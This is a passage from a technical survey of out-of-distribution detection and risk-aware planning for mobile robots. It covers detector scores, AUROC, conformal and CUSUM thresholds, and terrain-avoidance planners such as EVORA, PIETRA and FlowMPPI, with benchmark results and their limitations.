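The match is only approximate because real networks have finite width. To the extent that it holds, RND will miss what an ensemble misses. RND can also give high scores to harmless novelties, such as a repainted shopfront, because g is unrelated to the robot's task.

### Reconstruction and prediction errors

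An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. After training on familiar data, it should rebuild familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor uses the squared difference between an input and its rebuilt version as the score. Computing the score takes one pass through the network. But a powerful autoencoder may learn to rebuild almost anything, including inputs unlike its training data.

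A related score compares the robot's next state with the state that a dynamics model predicted. PEDM, one of the detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench*, draws many possible next states from an ensemble and keeps only the smallest error:

score = min_k ‖s_next − ŝ_k‖²

Taking the minimum gives a low score to any outcome that is plausible under the models. With a well-trained ensemble, both good and poor traction on the look-alike grass could therefore count as normal. The drawback is the computation needed to draw all those samples at every step.

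Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, combine forecasting and reconstruction in a detector called ODiSAR. A network forecasts the robot's next stretch of motion from its recent states, and a second output reconstructs that forecast. If the reconstruction is poor, ODiSAR treats the forecast as out-of-distribution, so it can raise an alarm before the robot completes the motion. It also repeats the forecast with random parts of the network switched off and uses the variance across these forecasts as a measure of confidence.

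Isaku and colleagues tested ODiSAR on a simulated wheeled robot that drove between waypoints in an office. After the first waypoint, they added 80 seconds of random noise to the robot's odometry, its running estimate of its position and movement. ODiSAR reached an AUROC of 96.52%.

### What an AUROC of 96% means

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation. The curve plots the share of OOD samples caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes.

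AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, so two detectors with similar AUROCs can perform differently at the one threshold the robot uses. In the office test, plain forecasting error had an AUROC of 96.56%, practically the same as ODiSAR's. But with each detector's threshold set to catch 95% of the noisy samples, plain error gave false alarms on 12% of the normal samples, compared with 5.6% for ODiSAR.

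When real shifts are rare, a false alarm rate of 5.6% can make most alarms false. If one sample in 100 is OOD, then out of 10,000 samples the detector would catch 95 of the 100 OOD samples and raise 554 false alarms on the other 9,900. Only about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

The office test also covered only one kind of sensor noise in one simulated building. ODiSAR labeled every verdict in that test as confident, and Isaku and colleagues suspect it was overconfident.

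A detector's test results also depend on the choice of normal samples. Prediction errors often grow during a run even when nothing is wrong, for example as a robot approaches an obstacle. If the fault always starts partway through the run, a detector can appear to work just by giving later moments higher scores. To avoid this, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared each score after the fault with the score at the same moment of a matching fault-free run. In their earlier test, this correction had reduced one detector's AUROC from 90% to 54%.

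### How the scores compare

The later test covered 15 detectors in six simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft, walking on several legs and playing a simple video game. The faults were sensor noise, sensor dropouts, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. The table shows average results for six of the detectors. The delay is the number of steps from the start of a fault to the first alarm.

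| Score | AUROC | False-alarm rate when catching 95% of faulty steps | Delay (steps) | Time per score (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 82.7% | 38.5% | 53.1 | 0.04 |
| Autoencoder | 86.1% | 32.9% | 30.7 | 0.6 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 86.4% | 34.5% | 27.1 | 2.9 |
| Prediction error, one model | 91.1% | 24.0% | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction error, PEDM | 91.7% | 22.0% | 12.5 | 222 |
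| ACTI | 95.8% | 12.8% | 11.1 | 1.7 |

The scores that compare predictions with outcomes did clearly better than those that use only the inputs. A single prediction model did almost as well as PEDM in less than a hundredth of the computing time. The detection delays call for some caution because Mittag and colleagues set the thresholds so that about 5% of normal steps raised an alarm. At that rate, a score made of independent random numbers would also raise its first alarm after about 20 steps.

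ACTI, the detector that Mittag and colleagues designed, compares a model that predicts the next state with one that works backwards to the previous state. The backward model added nothing, and they recommend leaving it out. Much of the improvement came from averaging the score over 20 steps. At medium fault severity, this raised the AUROC from 92.9% to 96.9% but delayed alarms by four steps. Comparing each score with the normal value for that moment of the run gave a smaller gain. This would be hard to do on a delivery robot, because its trips don't follow a common timetable.

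Some faults in *OOD-RL-Bench* were hard for every method to detect. The best AUROC was only 69.7% for delayed sensor readings and 63.6% for a change in dynamics that occurred only when the lander fired its main engine.

Neither test included normalizing flows or RND. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compares these with the Mahalanobis distance as ways to predict the failures of a learned robot policy. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing would score 50%. On tasks the detectors had seen, the Mahalanobis distance scored 63.7%, RND 62.8% and a flow-based score 61.8%. On new tasks, the flow-based score was highest at 67.4%, followed by the Mahalanobis distance at 61.1% and RND at 55.1%. Most of these figures varied by several percentage points between repetitions, so there is no clear winner, but they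 do show that predicting failure is much harder than detecting added noise.

### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from a calibration set, which contains familiar examples that developers keep out of the training data. The developers choose a false-alarm target δ, score the N calibration examples, and use the Kth smallest score as the threshold, where K is (N + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up to a whole number.

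With N = 100 calibration scores and a false alarm target of 5%, the formula gives 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, so the threshold is the 96th smallest score. The 100 scores divide the number line into 101 intervals, and the score of a new example from familiar conditions is equally likely to fall into any of them. Five intervals lie above the 96th score, so the probability of a false alarm is 5/101, or 4.95%. The method works for any score and any distribution of the data, but a 5% target needs at least 19 calibration examples.

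The figure of 4.95% is an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have collected. In practice they collect one, and it may be unrepresentative. For one fixed set, the coverage (the share of familiar examples that raise no alarm) follows a Beta distribution:

coverage ~ Beta(K, N + 1 − K)

In the example, this is Beta(96, 5), with a mean of 95.05% and a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. The robot's actual false-alarm rate has a 44% chance of being above 5% and a 9% chance of being above 8%. With 1,000 calibration examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

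*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) describes SODA-MPC, a system that uses ensemble disagreement to decide when to switch to a more cautious controller. The paper prints the two parameters in the reverse of the order used here. With the numbers above, that version would give an average coverage of about 5%, so it describes the false-alarm rate instead. The paper's formula for average coverage, K/(N + 1), agrees with the order used here.

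### What the guarantee leaves out

The calculation assumes that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but consecutive camera frames don't, because each closely resembles the one before. A hundred frames from one sunny trip contain far less information than one frame from each of a hundred trips, and a threshold set using only the sunny trip may be badly wrong on a cloudy day.

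Contreras and colleagues dealt with this by taking one data point from each of 100 recorded pedestrian paths. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) cautions that real robot data are usually correlated in time, and that wear, sensor drift and changing surroundings also weaken the guarantee after deployment. Some theoretical results apply to correlated data. According to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), Oliveira and colleagues have proved that a standard form of conformal prediction still works for many non-exchangeable processes, with some loss of coverage.

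Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but not missed detections. A monitor that assigned every input a random score would meet the 5% false-alarm target exactly, but it would catch only 5% of the dangerous cases.

Developers can instead calibrate a monitor to limit missed detections. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) credits Luo and colleagues with a robot warning system that has a provable limit on its rate of missed detections. But such a guarantee requires examples of the situations the monitor should catch, and it applies only to new situations of the same kind. Collecting these examples means letting a robot fail, so developers often have few of them.

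### How false alarms add up

A low false-alarm rate per step can still produce frequent alarms, because a robot checks its score many times on each trip. If each check has a 4% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 steps is:

1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56%

A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per check that runs ten checks a second will raise 30 false alarms a minute on average. Correlation between checks doesn't change this average, but it makes the alarms cluster, so more trips pass without any.

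Contreras and colleagues tested a detector on recorded city traffic. They calibrated it for an error rate of about 4% per data point and flagged a pedestrian's whole path if any step crossed the threshold. The detector flagged 13.9% of the 6,230 normal paths. A pedestrian who stayed in view for a whole recording appeared in 41 time steps, and 41 independent checks would have given at least one false alarm 81% of the time. The bunching of false alarms within the same paths probably explains much of the difference, although many pedestrians were in view for less time and so had fewer chances to trigger one.

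Developers can calibrate on whole runs by recording the highest score from each familiar run and applying the conformal formula to these maxima. A new run then has at most the target probability of raising any false alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses this approach because the steps within a run are correlated. The runs must still be exchangeable, and a new run must not be longer than the calibration allows for.

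Calibrating on whole runs needs much more data, because each run supplies only one calibration score. With ten runs, the formula cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%. The threshold is also higher than one set on single steps, so the monitor will miss more real shifts.

### Requiring two signs of trouble

A monitor can also reduce false alarms by requiring several kinds of evidence. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a system that does this for policies that learn from human demonstrations and produce a short sequence of actions at a time. FIPER raises an alarm only if recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy is also uncertain about its next actions.

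FIPER adds up RND scores for the observations over a sliding window, so that one odd camera frame has limited effect. It applies RND to the features that the policy extracts from the images, because changes in these are more likely to affect the policy's behaviour. To score the actions, it draws a batch of action sequences from the policy and estimates their entropy, a measure of how scattered they are. Entropy is more suitable than variance here because it stays fairly low when the sequences form a few tight groups. If half the sequences pass a bollard on the left and half on the right, for example, their variance is high even though the policy may have little uncertainty about either route.

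Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five manipulation tasks, such as stacking blocks, folding a rope and pushing a chair, and altered the objects or starting positions to cause failures. FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 67% for the observation score alone and 74% for the action score alone. But it raised alarms later, on average 30% of the way through the maximum run length, compared with 18% for the observation score and 25% for the action score. Requiring both signs before raising an alarm caught 91% of failures and raised no alarm in 65% of successful runs. Raising an alarm on either sign caught every failure but raised no alarm in only 5% of successful runs.

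These results used a threshold that changes during the run and has no conformal guarantee. With a threshold that has one, FIPER detected 72% of failures and raised no alarm in 84% of successful runs. Even then, the guarantee doesn't strictly hold, because Römer and colleagues used the same runs to train the RND model and to set the thresholds. None of the tasks involved a robot navigating among people or over rough ground, so the figures may not carry over to navigation.

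The length of the window affects both false alarms and how early a monitor raises an alarm. When Römer and colleagues used only the current step's score, the monitors flagged most of the successful runs. When they summed the scores from the start of the run, the alarms came much later. This total grows with time, so it identified failed runs mainly because they were longer.

### Accumulating weak evidence

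Sequential change detection offers another way to combine scores over time. Its classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. At each step, it adds the new score d_t to a running total W, subtracts a fixed offset ζ, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + d_t − ζ)

The monitor raises an alarm when the total W passes a threshold b. Suppose scores are normally about 1, the offset is 1.5 and the threshold is 3. The total then keeps returning to zero in normal conditions. A single score of 4 raises it to 2.5, after which it falls by 0.5 per step without triggering an alarm. If the scores rise to 2.2 and stay there, the total grows by 0.7 per step and passes the threshold on the fifth step. CUSUM therefore detects the small lasting change but ignores the larger brief one, which suits a robot that can fill in one bad camera frame but not a long run of them.

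Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, adapt CUSUM to forecasts of how other road users will move. Even under familiar conditions, forecasting errors switch between a low level in steady traffic and a high one in dense or abrupt traffic, so a simple detector could wrongly flag every busy junction as a distribution shift. This switching is most frequent in areas crowded with pedestrians.

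Their detector, DC-MMD, compares the recent pattern of errors with the pattern in familiar data:

1. Collect the forecasting errors in blocks of 50 steps.
2. Pair each error with the one before it. The pairs show how often the errors switch between low and high, as well as how large they are.
3. Measure the difference between the pairs in the block and those in the familiar data, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
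4. Use this difference as d_t in the CUSUM formula, with one update per block.

The MMD relies on a function k that measures how similar two points are. If X and X′ are random pairs from the block, and Y and Y′ are random pairs from the familiar data, then:

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the last is twice the average similarity between the groups. The result is zero when the distributions are the same. The method therefore doesn't need a description of the shift in advance.

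Guo and Su show that as the threshold b rises, the guaranteed average time before a false alarm grows exponentially, while the limit on the detection delay grows only in proportion to b. Unlike a conformal threshold on single steps, this threshold limits false alarms over time. The guarantee assumes that the errors in familiar traffic follow the switching pattern Guo and Su describe.

The tests of DC-MMD used recorded traffic from highways and cities. Shifts were created by moving the recorded vehicle paths by about half a metre on average, which more than doubled the forecasting errors. At comparable false-alarm rates, DC-MMD cut the detection delay by 15–35% compared with the best of the other sequential detectors. In one test, a simpler version of CUSUM did about as well, with a delay of 16.4 steps against 16.7 for DC-MMD, when its designers had assumed the right size of shift.

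The false-alarm rates were still high. At a setting that caught 95% of the shifted samples, DC-MMD flagged 24% of the normal ones on highways and 39% in dense city traffic, compared with 36% and 51% for the next best method. The shifts were also artificial, so the results don't show how the detector would respond to snow or a failing sensor. The absolute delays are hard to interpret, because Guo and Su report averages of under 20 steps for an algorithm that checks for an alarm only once every 50 steps. Detection is delayed further because the monitor can't calculate each error until the road user has moved.

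CUSUM doesn't always speed up detection. In the 15-detector test by Mittag and colleagues, DEXTER, which scores patterns in recent sensor readings, took 46 steps on average to raise an alarm. Adding a CUSUM rule increased the delay to 132 steps and left the AUROC at about 90%. Part of the extra delay may come from setting the CUSUM version's threshold on whole runs. A basic CUSUM applied directly to the sensor readings did worse, with an AUROC of 74% and a delay of 183 steps.

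## Making the planner avoid unfamiliar terrain

An alarm applies to the whole robot, but unfamiliar conditions often affect only part of the scene. A delivery robot may have ordinary pavement on its left and, on its right, a strip of wood chippings unlike anything in its training data. MPPI already adds up a cost along every rollout, so a designer can join the monitor to the planner by charging for unfamiliar ground:

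1. Divide the local map into cells and score how unfamiliar each one is.
2. Mark the cells whose score passes a threshold.
3. Add a penalty to a rollout for each time step it spends in a marked cell.
4. Weight and average the rollouts as usual.

In the wet lawn example, the lawn gets 73% of the weight because the model wrongly predicts a crossing time of 8 seconds. Suppose the monitor marks the lawn as unfamiliar. The predicted crossing takes 80 steps of 0.1 seconds, so a penalty of 0.1 per step raises its cost from 8 to 16. The lawn's weight then falls to 5%, the same as if the model had predicted the slippery grass correctly. The monitor's score shows only that the traction estimate is based on little data, not how slippery the grass is.

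A false alarm in this scheme makes the robot take a detour rather than stop. The scheme needs out-of-distribution scores based on the model's inputs, because the robot can measure prediction errors only after it has driven onto the terrain.

### How EVORA models traction

EVORA, by Cai and colleagues, established the approach for this kind of planner in 2023. An earlier planner by Lee and colleagues penalized uncertain terrain but simulated each rollout with the robot's average behaviour. EVORA added a fuller model of traction and simulated the rollouts with a pessimistic value from that model.

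In its outdoor tests, EVORA builds its map from a laser scanner and a camera. A semantic segmentation network labels each part of the image as one of 24 terrain types, and the map stores these labels along with the height of the ground. A second network takes the patch of map around a cell and predicts a probability for each of a set of traction values between 0 and 1, separately for driving forwards and for turning. The predicted distribution can have two peaks, which suits the look-alike grass, where the robot keeps either 90% or 20% of its speed.

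Traction values have an order, and the usual training loss for probabilities, cross-entropy, ignores it. Suppose the true traction is always in the lowest of three bins. The predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) have the same cross-entropy, although the second puts half its probability on the highest traction. Cai and colleagues therefore add a loss based on the squared earth mover's distance, which compares running totals:

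EMD² = Σ_b (P_b − Y_b)²

P_b and Y_b are the cumulative predicted and true probabilities up to bin b. The first prediction scores 0.25 and the second 0.5, so training penalizes the larger mistake more.

For the unfamiliarity score, EVORA uses a normalizing flow to estimate the density of the features inside the traction network. These features contain what the network uses to predict traction, so the score should respond less to irrelevant novelty than a score based on raw images. EVORA then rescales the density p to a confidence score:

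g = (p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min)

Here p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest densities in the training data. A negative score means a cell is less familiar than anything in the training set. The planner treats cells scoring below a chosen threshold as OOD, and raising the threshold makes it avoid more ground.

The density also affects the traction estimate itself. EVORA mixes the network's prediction with a prior, the distribution it assumes before seeing any data:

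mixed distribution = (n₀ × prior + n × prediction) / (n₀ + n)

The evidence n is proportional to the density, and n₀ is fixed. The prior in EVORA is uniform, so on very unfamiliar ground the mixture gives every traction value about the same probability.

### Planning for poor traction

EVORA uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of this distribution, which is the average of the worst outcomes, instead of the average of all outcomes. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the share of outcomes that counts as the worst. The worst outcomes are the lowest values for traction and the highest for a cost. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average.

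Half the patches of the look-alike grass are muddy, so the worst 80% consists of all the muddy patches and three-fifths of the firm ones. With α = 0.8, the CVaR is therefore (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) / 0.8 ≈ 0.46. The table shows how α changes the predicted time to cross 8 m of this grass at a commanded speed of 1 m/s.

| α | Traction used in the rollout | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 14.5 s |
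| 0.8 | 0.46 | 17.3 s |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 40 s |

If a paved detour takes 16 seconds, the planner crosses the grass at α = 1 and takes the detour at α = 0.8.

The planner can instead apply CVaR to the cost of the whole trip. It draws many possible traction maps, runs every candidate on all of them and averages the worst costs for each one. Cai and colleagues tested this with 1,024 candidates and 1,024 maps, about a million rollouts per cycle. The planner could replan 15 times a second, while planners that didn't sample maps could exceed 50. EVORA's method needs less computation and relies on low traction usually making a robot slower to reach its goal. Cai and colleagues caution that such a simple relation may not hold for more complicated systems or other tasks.

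Too much pessimism can also lower the success rate. In a simulated arena with 70% vegetation, lowering α improved the success rate at first, but the rate then levelled off and fell because the rollouts became too short. With the test's top speed of 3 m/s and 10-second horizon, a rollout covers up to 30 m at full traction, but only 3 m if the planner assumes a traction of 0.1. The robot can then get stuck in a dead end that it would have avoided with a longer rollout. A cruder planner that assumed no slip and put a heavy penalty on all vegetation had the best success rate in this arena, although the CVaR planners could reach the goal faster if the user accepted more failures.

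### Does avoiding unfamiliar ground help?

Cai and colleagues first tested the detector on computer-generated terrain, where they knew which cells had slopes or heights absent from the training data. The detector reached an AUROC of 83.4% in a comparison of training methods that used only part of the final loss. Training the density model separately from the traction network, with a simpler loss, gave 66.5%.

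To test navigation, Cai and colleagues used data that a wheeled robot had collected in two real forests. They trained the models on the first forest and simulated driving in the second, with two pairs of start and goal positions and 10 runs per pair at each threshold. As the threshold increased, the success rate rose by up to 30%, but the trips took longer. At a threshold of 0.75, the robot nearly always reached the goal, though it would also avoid any terrain in its own training data that scored below 0.75. They chose routes that crossed the most challenging unfamiliar parts of the forest, so the gain on an average route would probably be smaller.

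They also compared adding a penalty for the marked cells with assuming zero traction there. Success rates were similar, but penalties gave shorter travel times, which they attribute to the planner finding a way around more easily. The reason may be EVORA's cost function. A rollout that enters a zero-traction cell stops, and its final cost depends on the remaining distance. If it stops 5 m from the goal, it can have a lower final cost than a rollout that has started a detour and ends 7 m away, so the planner may keep driving towards the barrier. A penalty raises the cost of the blocked route as soon as the rollout enters it.

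The outdoor test used Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, with a traction model trained on five minutes of walking. The test area had much taller vegetation than the training area. When the planner avoided cells with negative confidence scores, Spot made three round trips without human intervention. Without this avoidance, Spot was more prone to getting stuck, and people had to steer it to a place from which it could continue. Avoidance also made the trips faster because Spot spent less time stuck, whereas it had not made trips faster in the simulated forest. The test shows that the method can work on a real robot, but six one-way trips over one route give little idea of how often it will.

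### When avoidance is the mistake

EVORA depends on correct terrain labels. Its density score uses the labels and heights in the map, not the original image, so if the segmentation network labels a sheet of ice as concrete, the cell will be scored as familiar, flat concrete. Cai and colleagues warn that the system may fail when lighting or season makes a place look too different from the training environment, and that uncertainty in the perception software needs to be handled separately.

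Penalties also lose their effect when all the terrain within reach is unfamiliar. After a snowfall, for example, rollouts that move at the same speed may all get about the same penalty. The penalty then cancels out of MPPI's weights, and the robot chooses among those routes as if it had no monitor. A hard ban would leave the robot with no permitted route. In Spot's trials on ordinary vegetation, a planner that heavily penalized grass and bushes struggled to find a route because they covered most of the area.

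A detour along a familiar route may be unnecessary, because unfamiliar ground can be harmless. *PIVOT* (2026) suggests how much excessive caution might hinder a robot, although the overcautious method in its tests judged terrain by shape rather than familiarity. On a 1,277 m route, that method needed 11 human interventions, eight of them false alarms, and drove only 12.3% of a grassy stretch by itself. PIVOT, which judges terrain with a model trained on both images and text, needed three interventions, none of them false alarms, but took 65 minutes, compared with 45 for the shape-based method.

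### Falling back on physics

Cai, Queeney and colleagues (2024), in *PIETRA*, proposed a way to cross unfamiliar ground instead of always avoiding it. A steep ramp may be absent from the training data, but a simple formula can still estimate its effect on traction. PIETRA keeps EVORA's mixing formula but replaces the uniform prior with a physical model:

mixed distribution = (n_phys × physics + n × prediction) / (n_phys + n)

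Suppose n_phys is 12. On familiar ground with n = 108, the learned prediction gets 90% of the weight. If unfamiliar ground reduces n to 3, the physical model gets 80%. The planner therefore doesn't need a threshold for switching between the two.

The physical model estimates forward traction under each wheel from the slope s or, in vegetation, the plant height h:

traction on hard ground = (s_max − s) / s_max

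traction in vegetation = (h_max − h) / h_max

Results below 0 count as 0. In the tests on a small car, s_max corresponded to 30° and h_max was 0.2 m, slightly more than the diameter of the wheels. Plants 0.15 m tall would therefore give a traction of 0.25. The model also uses the height of the ground under the wheels to predict the robot's tilt, and the planner rejects routes where the CVaR of the tilt exceeds a limit. During training, an extra loss keeps the network's predictions close to the physical model.

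The first two columns of the table show prediction errors on simulated rocky terrain, measured by the squared earth mover's distance. The last column comes from indoor trials with the car, which Cai and colleagues had trained on flat floor and artificial turf. In the trials, the car encountered tall artificial bushes and a skateboard ramp.

| Method | Error on familiar terrain | Error on unfamiliar terrain | Failures in 20 car trials |
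|---|---|---|---|
| PIETRA | 2.68 | 2.78 | 1 |
| EVORA | 2.72 | 3.35 | 3 |
| Physical model alone | 2.93 | 3.10 | 4 |

The physical prior accounts for most of the improvement on unfamiliar terrain. Adding it to EVORA without the extra loss reduced the error from 3.35 to 2.87, while the extra loss alone reduced it to 3.32. A simpler system that switched to the physical model whenever the terrain was OOD had an error of 2.95, which supports mixing the learned and physical models gradually.

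In simulated navigation, PIETRA had the best success rate and travel time across 100 combinations of map and route. Cai and colleagues also tested a version of PIETRA that avoided OOD terrain, which was more conservative than the full system but still did better than EVORA. Comparing the two versions of PIETRA shows how much avoidance hurts performance more clearly than comparing PIETRA with EVORA, because PIETRA and EVORA also differ in how accurately they predict traction.

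The car trials are less conclusive because PIETRA failed once in 20 trials and EVORA three times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. EVORA failed all three times because the car took wide turns around unfamiliar terrain and left the 9.6 m by 8 m arena. Some of those turns would have fit in a larger space. The physical model alone overestimated the grip of the concrete floor, and the car using it missed the goal area twice and drove off the ramp too early twice. PIETRA's one failure was also at the ramp.

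PIETRA works only where its physics assumptions hold. Its formula for hard ground depends only on slope, so it assigns full traction to flat ice. In the simulations, PIETRA allowed for such errors by mixing a uniform distribution into the prior with a weight of 20%, but this would still leave most of the probability on good traction. The prior is therefore more dangerous than EVORA's uniform one when ice is labelled as concrete.

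### Ground the sensors cannot see

Terrain can also be uncertain because something blocks the robot's view, as when a bump hides a crater. The mapping software fills the gap with a smooth surface, so the planner may steer the robot into the crater. More training data wouldn't reveal the crater, but the robot could see it from a better position.

*ProTrav*, the planner tested near simulated cliffs, deals with this by generating many surfaces that fit the available measurements. *ProTrav* calculates the slope, roughness and step height of each surface and combines them into a cost. If μ is the average cost of a place and σ is the standard deviation, the planner charges:

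cost = μ + κσ

On the harder of its two cliff routes, the robot fell in all 10 runs with κ = 0, in eight with κ = 0.842, and in only one with κ = 1.645. On the easier route, it succeeded in eight of 10 runs with κ = 0, because averaging over many possible surfaces already revealed some of the danger. On well-observed mountain terrain, κ made little difference, which is useful because a penalty that stays small on well-measured ground causes few needless detours.

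*Occlusion-Aware, Quasi-Static, Stability-Oriented Trajectory Planning on Uneven Terrain* (Manoharan, Mundane and colleagues, 2026) makes the penalty depend on where the wheels would go, because a small blind spot under one wheel could tip the robot over, while a large one beside the route may not matter. The cross-entropy planner calculates how uncertainty about the ground would affect the robot's tilt and its four points of contact. In 180 simulated trials, the planner failed 34 times with this penalty and 62 times without it, with everything else unchanged.

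A rival method that banned cells above an uncertainty threshold failed 75 times. That method also used a different planner and terrain model, so the result doesn't show that graded penalties are better than bans. The robot also planned only once per trial, from its first view of the ground. With regular replanning, it could have seen some of the hidden ground as it approached, and the penalty might have made less difference.

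### Costs that depend on speed

Ground that is familiar at walking pace can be unfamiliar at a run, but EVORA gives it the same score at any planned speed. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (Singh, Aluckal and colleagues, 2026) includes the commanded velocity in the score for a four-legged robot. Its model predicts where the feet will land, using three networks with 20 random variations of each, and MPPI uses the spread of the 60 predictions as a cost. The model was trained only on flat ground at constant velocities, so both rough ground and unusual speeds should raise the cost.

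In 10 simulated runs, this planner had a mean "feasibility error" 37% lower than one that only avoided tall obstacles. Feasibility error is the gap between the stability predicted from the model's footholds and the stability calculated from the actual ones. It doesn't count falls. One run, in which the obstacle-only planner had an error of 81 and this planner had an error of 23, accounts for more than half of the difference. Without it, the reduction is about 22%. This planner had the lowest error in eight of the 10 runs, and a planner that avoided rough ground had the lowest in the other two.

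A penalty added at every time step favors crossing unfamiliar ground quickly, even if the score doesn't depend on speed. Suppose a marked patch is 2 m wide and the penalty is 5 per step of 0.1 seconds. Crossing at 1 m/s takes 20 steps, so the penalty adds up to 100, while crossing at 2 m/s takes 10 steps and adds up to 50. *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (2025) multiplies the risk cost at each step by the robot's speed, which would make the total 100 for both crossings. The risk cost in that paper is a CVaR, and it also depends on the angle at which the robot approaches an obstacle.

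### Changing the level of caution on the way

A fixed level of caution may be too high in thick vegetation and too low on a fast track. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) adjusts it during the drive. The system learns from about four hours of expert driving and predicts a distribution of cost for each map cell. MPPI uses the CVaR of this distribution. The system gradually becomes more cautious when the vehicle exceeds a set speed, and accepts more risk when the vehicle drops below a lower speed. Accepting more risk helps a robot that has stopped because every route looks too risky, but the rule would also make a vehicle less cautious when it is slow because the ground really is dangerous.

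Triest and colleagues tested the system on a full-size all-terrain vehicle over a snowy course of about 1.4 km. Traffic cones, absent from the training data, blocked part of the trail. Without CVaR, the planner underestimated the danger of the cones and tried to drive through them, but with CVaR it went around them on the grass. Over the whole course, the version without CVaR had two collisions and averaged 4.79 m/s, while the version with CVaR had none and averaged 4.49 m/s but still needed one human intervention. These figures appear to come from one run of each version, so they are weak evidence of the usual collision rate.

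TravSUITE has no separate score for unfamiliarity. It relies on the predicted costs being more spread out where the network lacks data. This happened with the cones, but it won't happen every time, because a network can predict a narrow range of costs for an object it has never seen. Triest and colleagues call their uncertainty estimate rudimentary and suggest that a more principled one could improve performance in OOD conditions.

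### Reducing needless detours

A planner that judges each cell separately can reject a route because of one bad spot that the robot would cross safely. *EGT* (Mundane, Manoharan and Singh, 2026) scores the whole drive instead. For each candidate path, a generative network predicts many ways the robot and its steering controller might follow it. The path's score is the share of these predictions in which the robot stays close enough to the path and gets far enough along it. A brief tilt doesn't lower the score if the robot recovers, but wheel slip does if it stops the robot or pushes it off course.

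In 650 simulated trials on terrain absent from the training data, this method rejected 2.2% of the safe paths and accepted 7.7% of the unsafe ones. Methods based on tilt limits or the margin before tipping over rejected between 11.4% and 39.5% of the safe paths. Mundane and colleagues then used the score in a planner that samples candidate paths and replans as the robot drives. This planner's failure rate was 24 to 42 percentage points lower than that of a planner based on uncertain elevation maps. The score relies on a learned network to predict the drives and has no separate check on whether those predictions are reliable, so it could accept more unsafe paths on ground that differs more from the training simulations than the test terrain did.

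The robot can also correct its model while driving. *Online Adaptation of Terrain-Aware Dynamics for Planning in Unstructured Environments* learns a set of basic motion patterns from drives over varied terrain. On new ground, it uses recent measurements to estimate how to combine these patterns, and the planner runs its rollouts with the updated model. After a short drive on wet grass, a robot could then predict its slip without having to avoid the rest of the lawn. The correction needs measurements from the new ground, so the robot can't use it to judge whether the first metre is safe.

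## Learned sampling distributions and policies in unfamiliar surroundings

A planner with an accurate dynamics model can still fail in unfamiliar surroundings if a neural network chooses which actions it simulates. Basic MPPI samples actions using Gaussian noise that ignores obstacles, so in a cluttered room most of its samples may hit something. A network trained on many rooms can produce samples that avoid obstacles and head for the goal, but in a room unlike those, its samples may cluster on bad routes. *RAIBO-Wagon* (2026), which also uses a learned sampler, to navigate a legged robot towing a wagon, states that the quality of the initial samples limits what MPPI can achieve because MPPI explores only through small random changes.

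### How FlowMPPI produces its samples

Power and Berenson (2022), in *Variational Inference MPC using Normalizing Flows and Out-of-Distribution Projection*, introduced a planner of this kind called FlowMPPI. It uses a normalizing flow, but in the opposite direction from EVORA. Instead of calculating the density of an input, the flow turns random numbers into action sequences:

1. The planner stores its map as a grid in which each cell holds the distance to the nearest obstacle.
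2. An encoder compresses the grid into a short list of numbers h, called the encoding.
3. Another network combines h with the start and the goal to give a context c.
4. The flow takes c and a random Gaussian vector z, and outputs an action sequence u = f(z, c). Different values of z can give different routes.

Power and Berenson trained one version for a point robot on 10,000 random maps of disc-shaped obstacles, and another for a simulated quadrotor on 20,000 maps of spheres. During training, the flow produces a batch of sequences, and a program simulates them and calculates their costs S_i. It then adjusts the networks to reduce this loss:

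L_flow = −Σ_i w_i log q(u_i | c), with w_i proportional to exp(−S_i / α) / q(u_i | c)^β

Here q(u | c) is the probability density with which the flow produces sequence u. Low-cost sequences get large weights, so training makes them more likely. Dividing by the density gives extra weight to sequences that the flow rarely produces, which keeps the samples varied. The constants α and β set the balance between these two effects.

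At run time, FlowMPPI takes half its samples from the flow and half from Gaussian noise around the previous plan, then weights and averages them as usual. Power and Berenson found that the flow needed few samples to find a route to the goal but was poor at refining it, because small changes in z often caused large changes in the actions. Gaussian noise is better at improving a route that already works.

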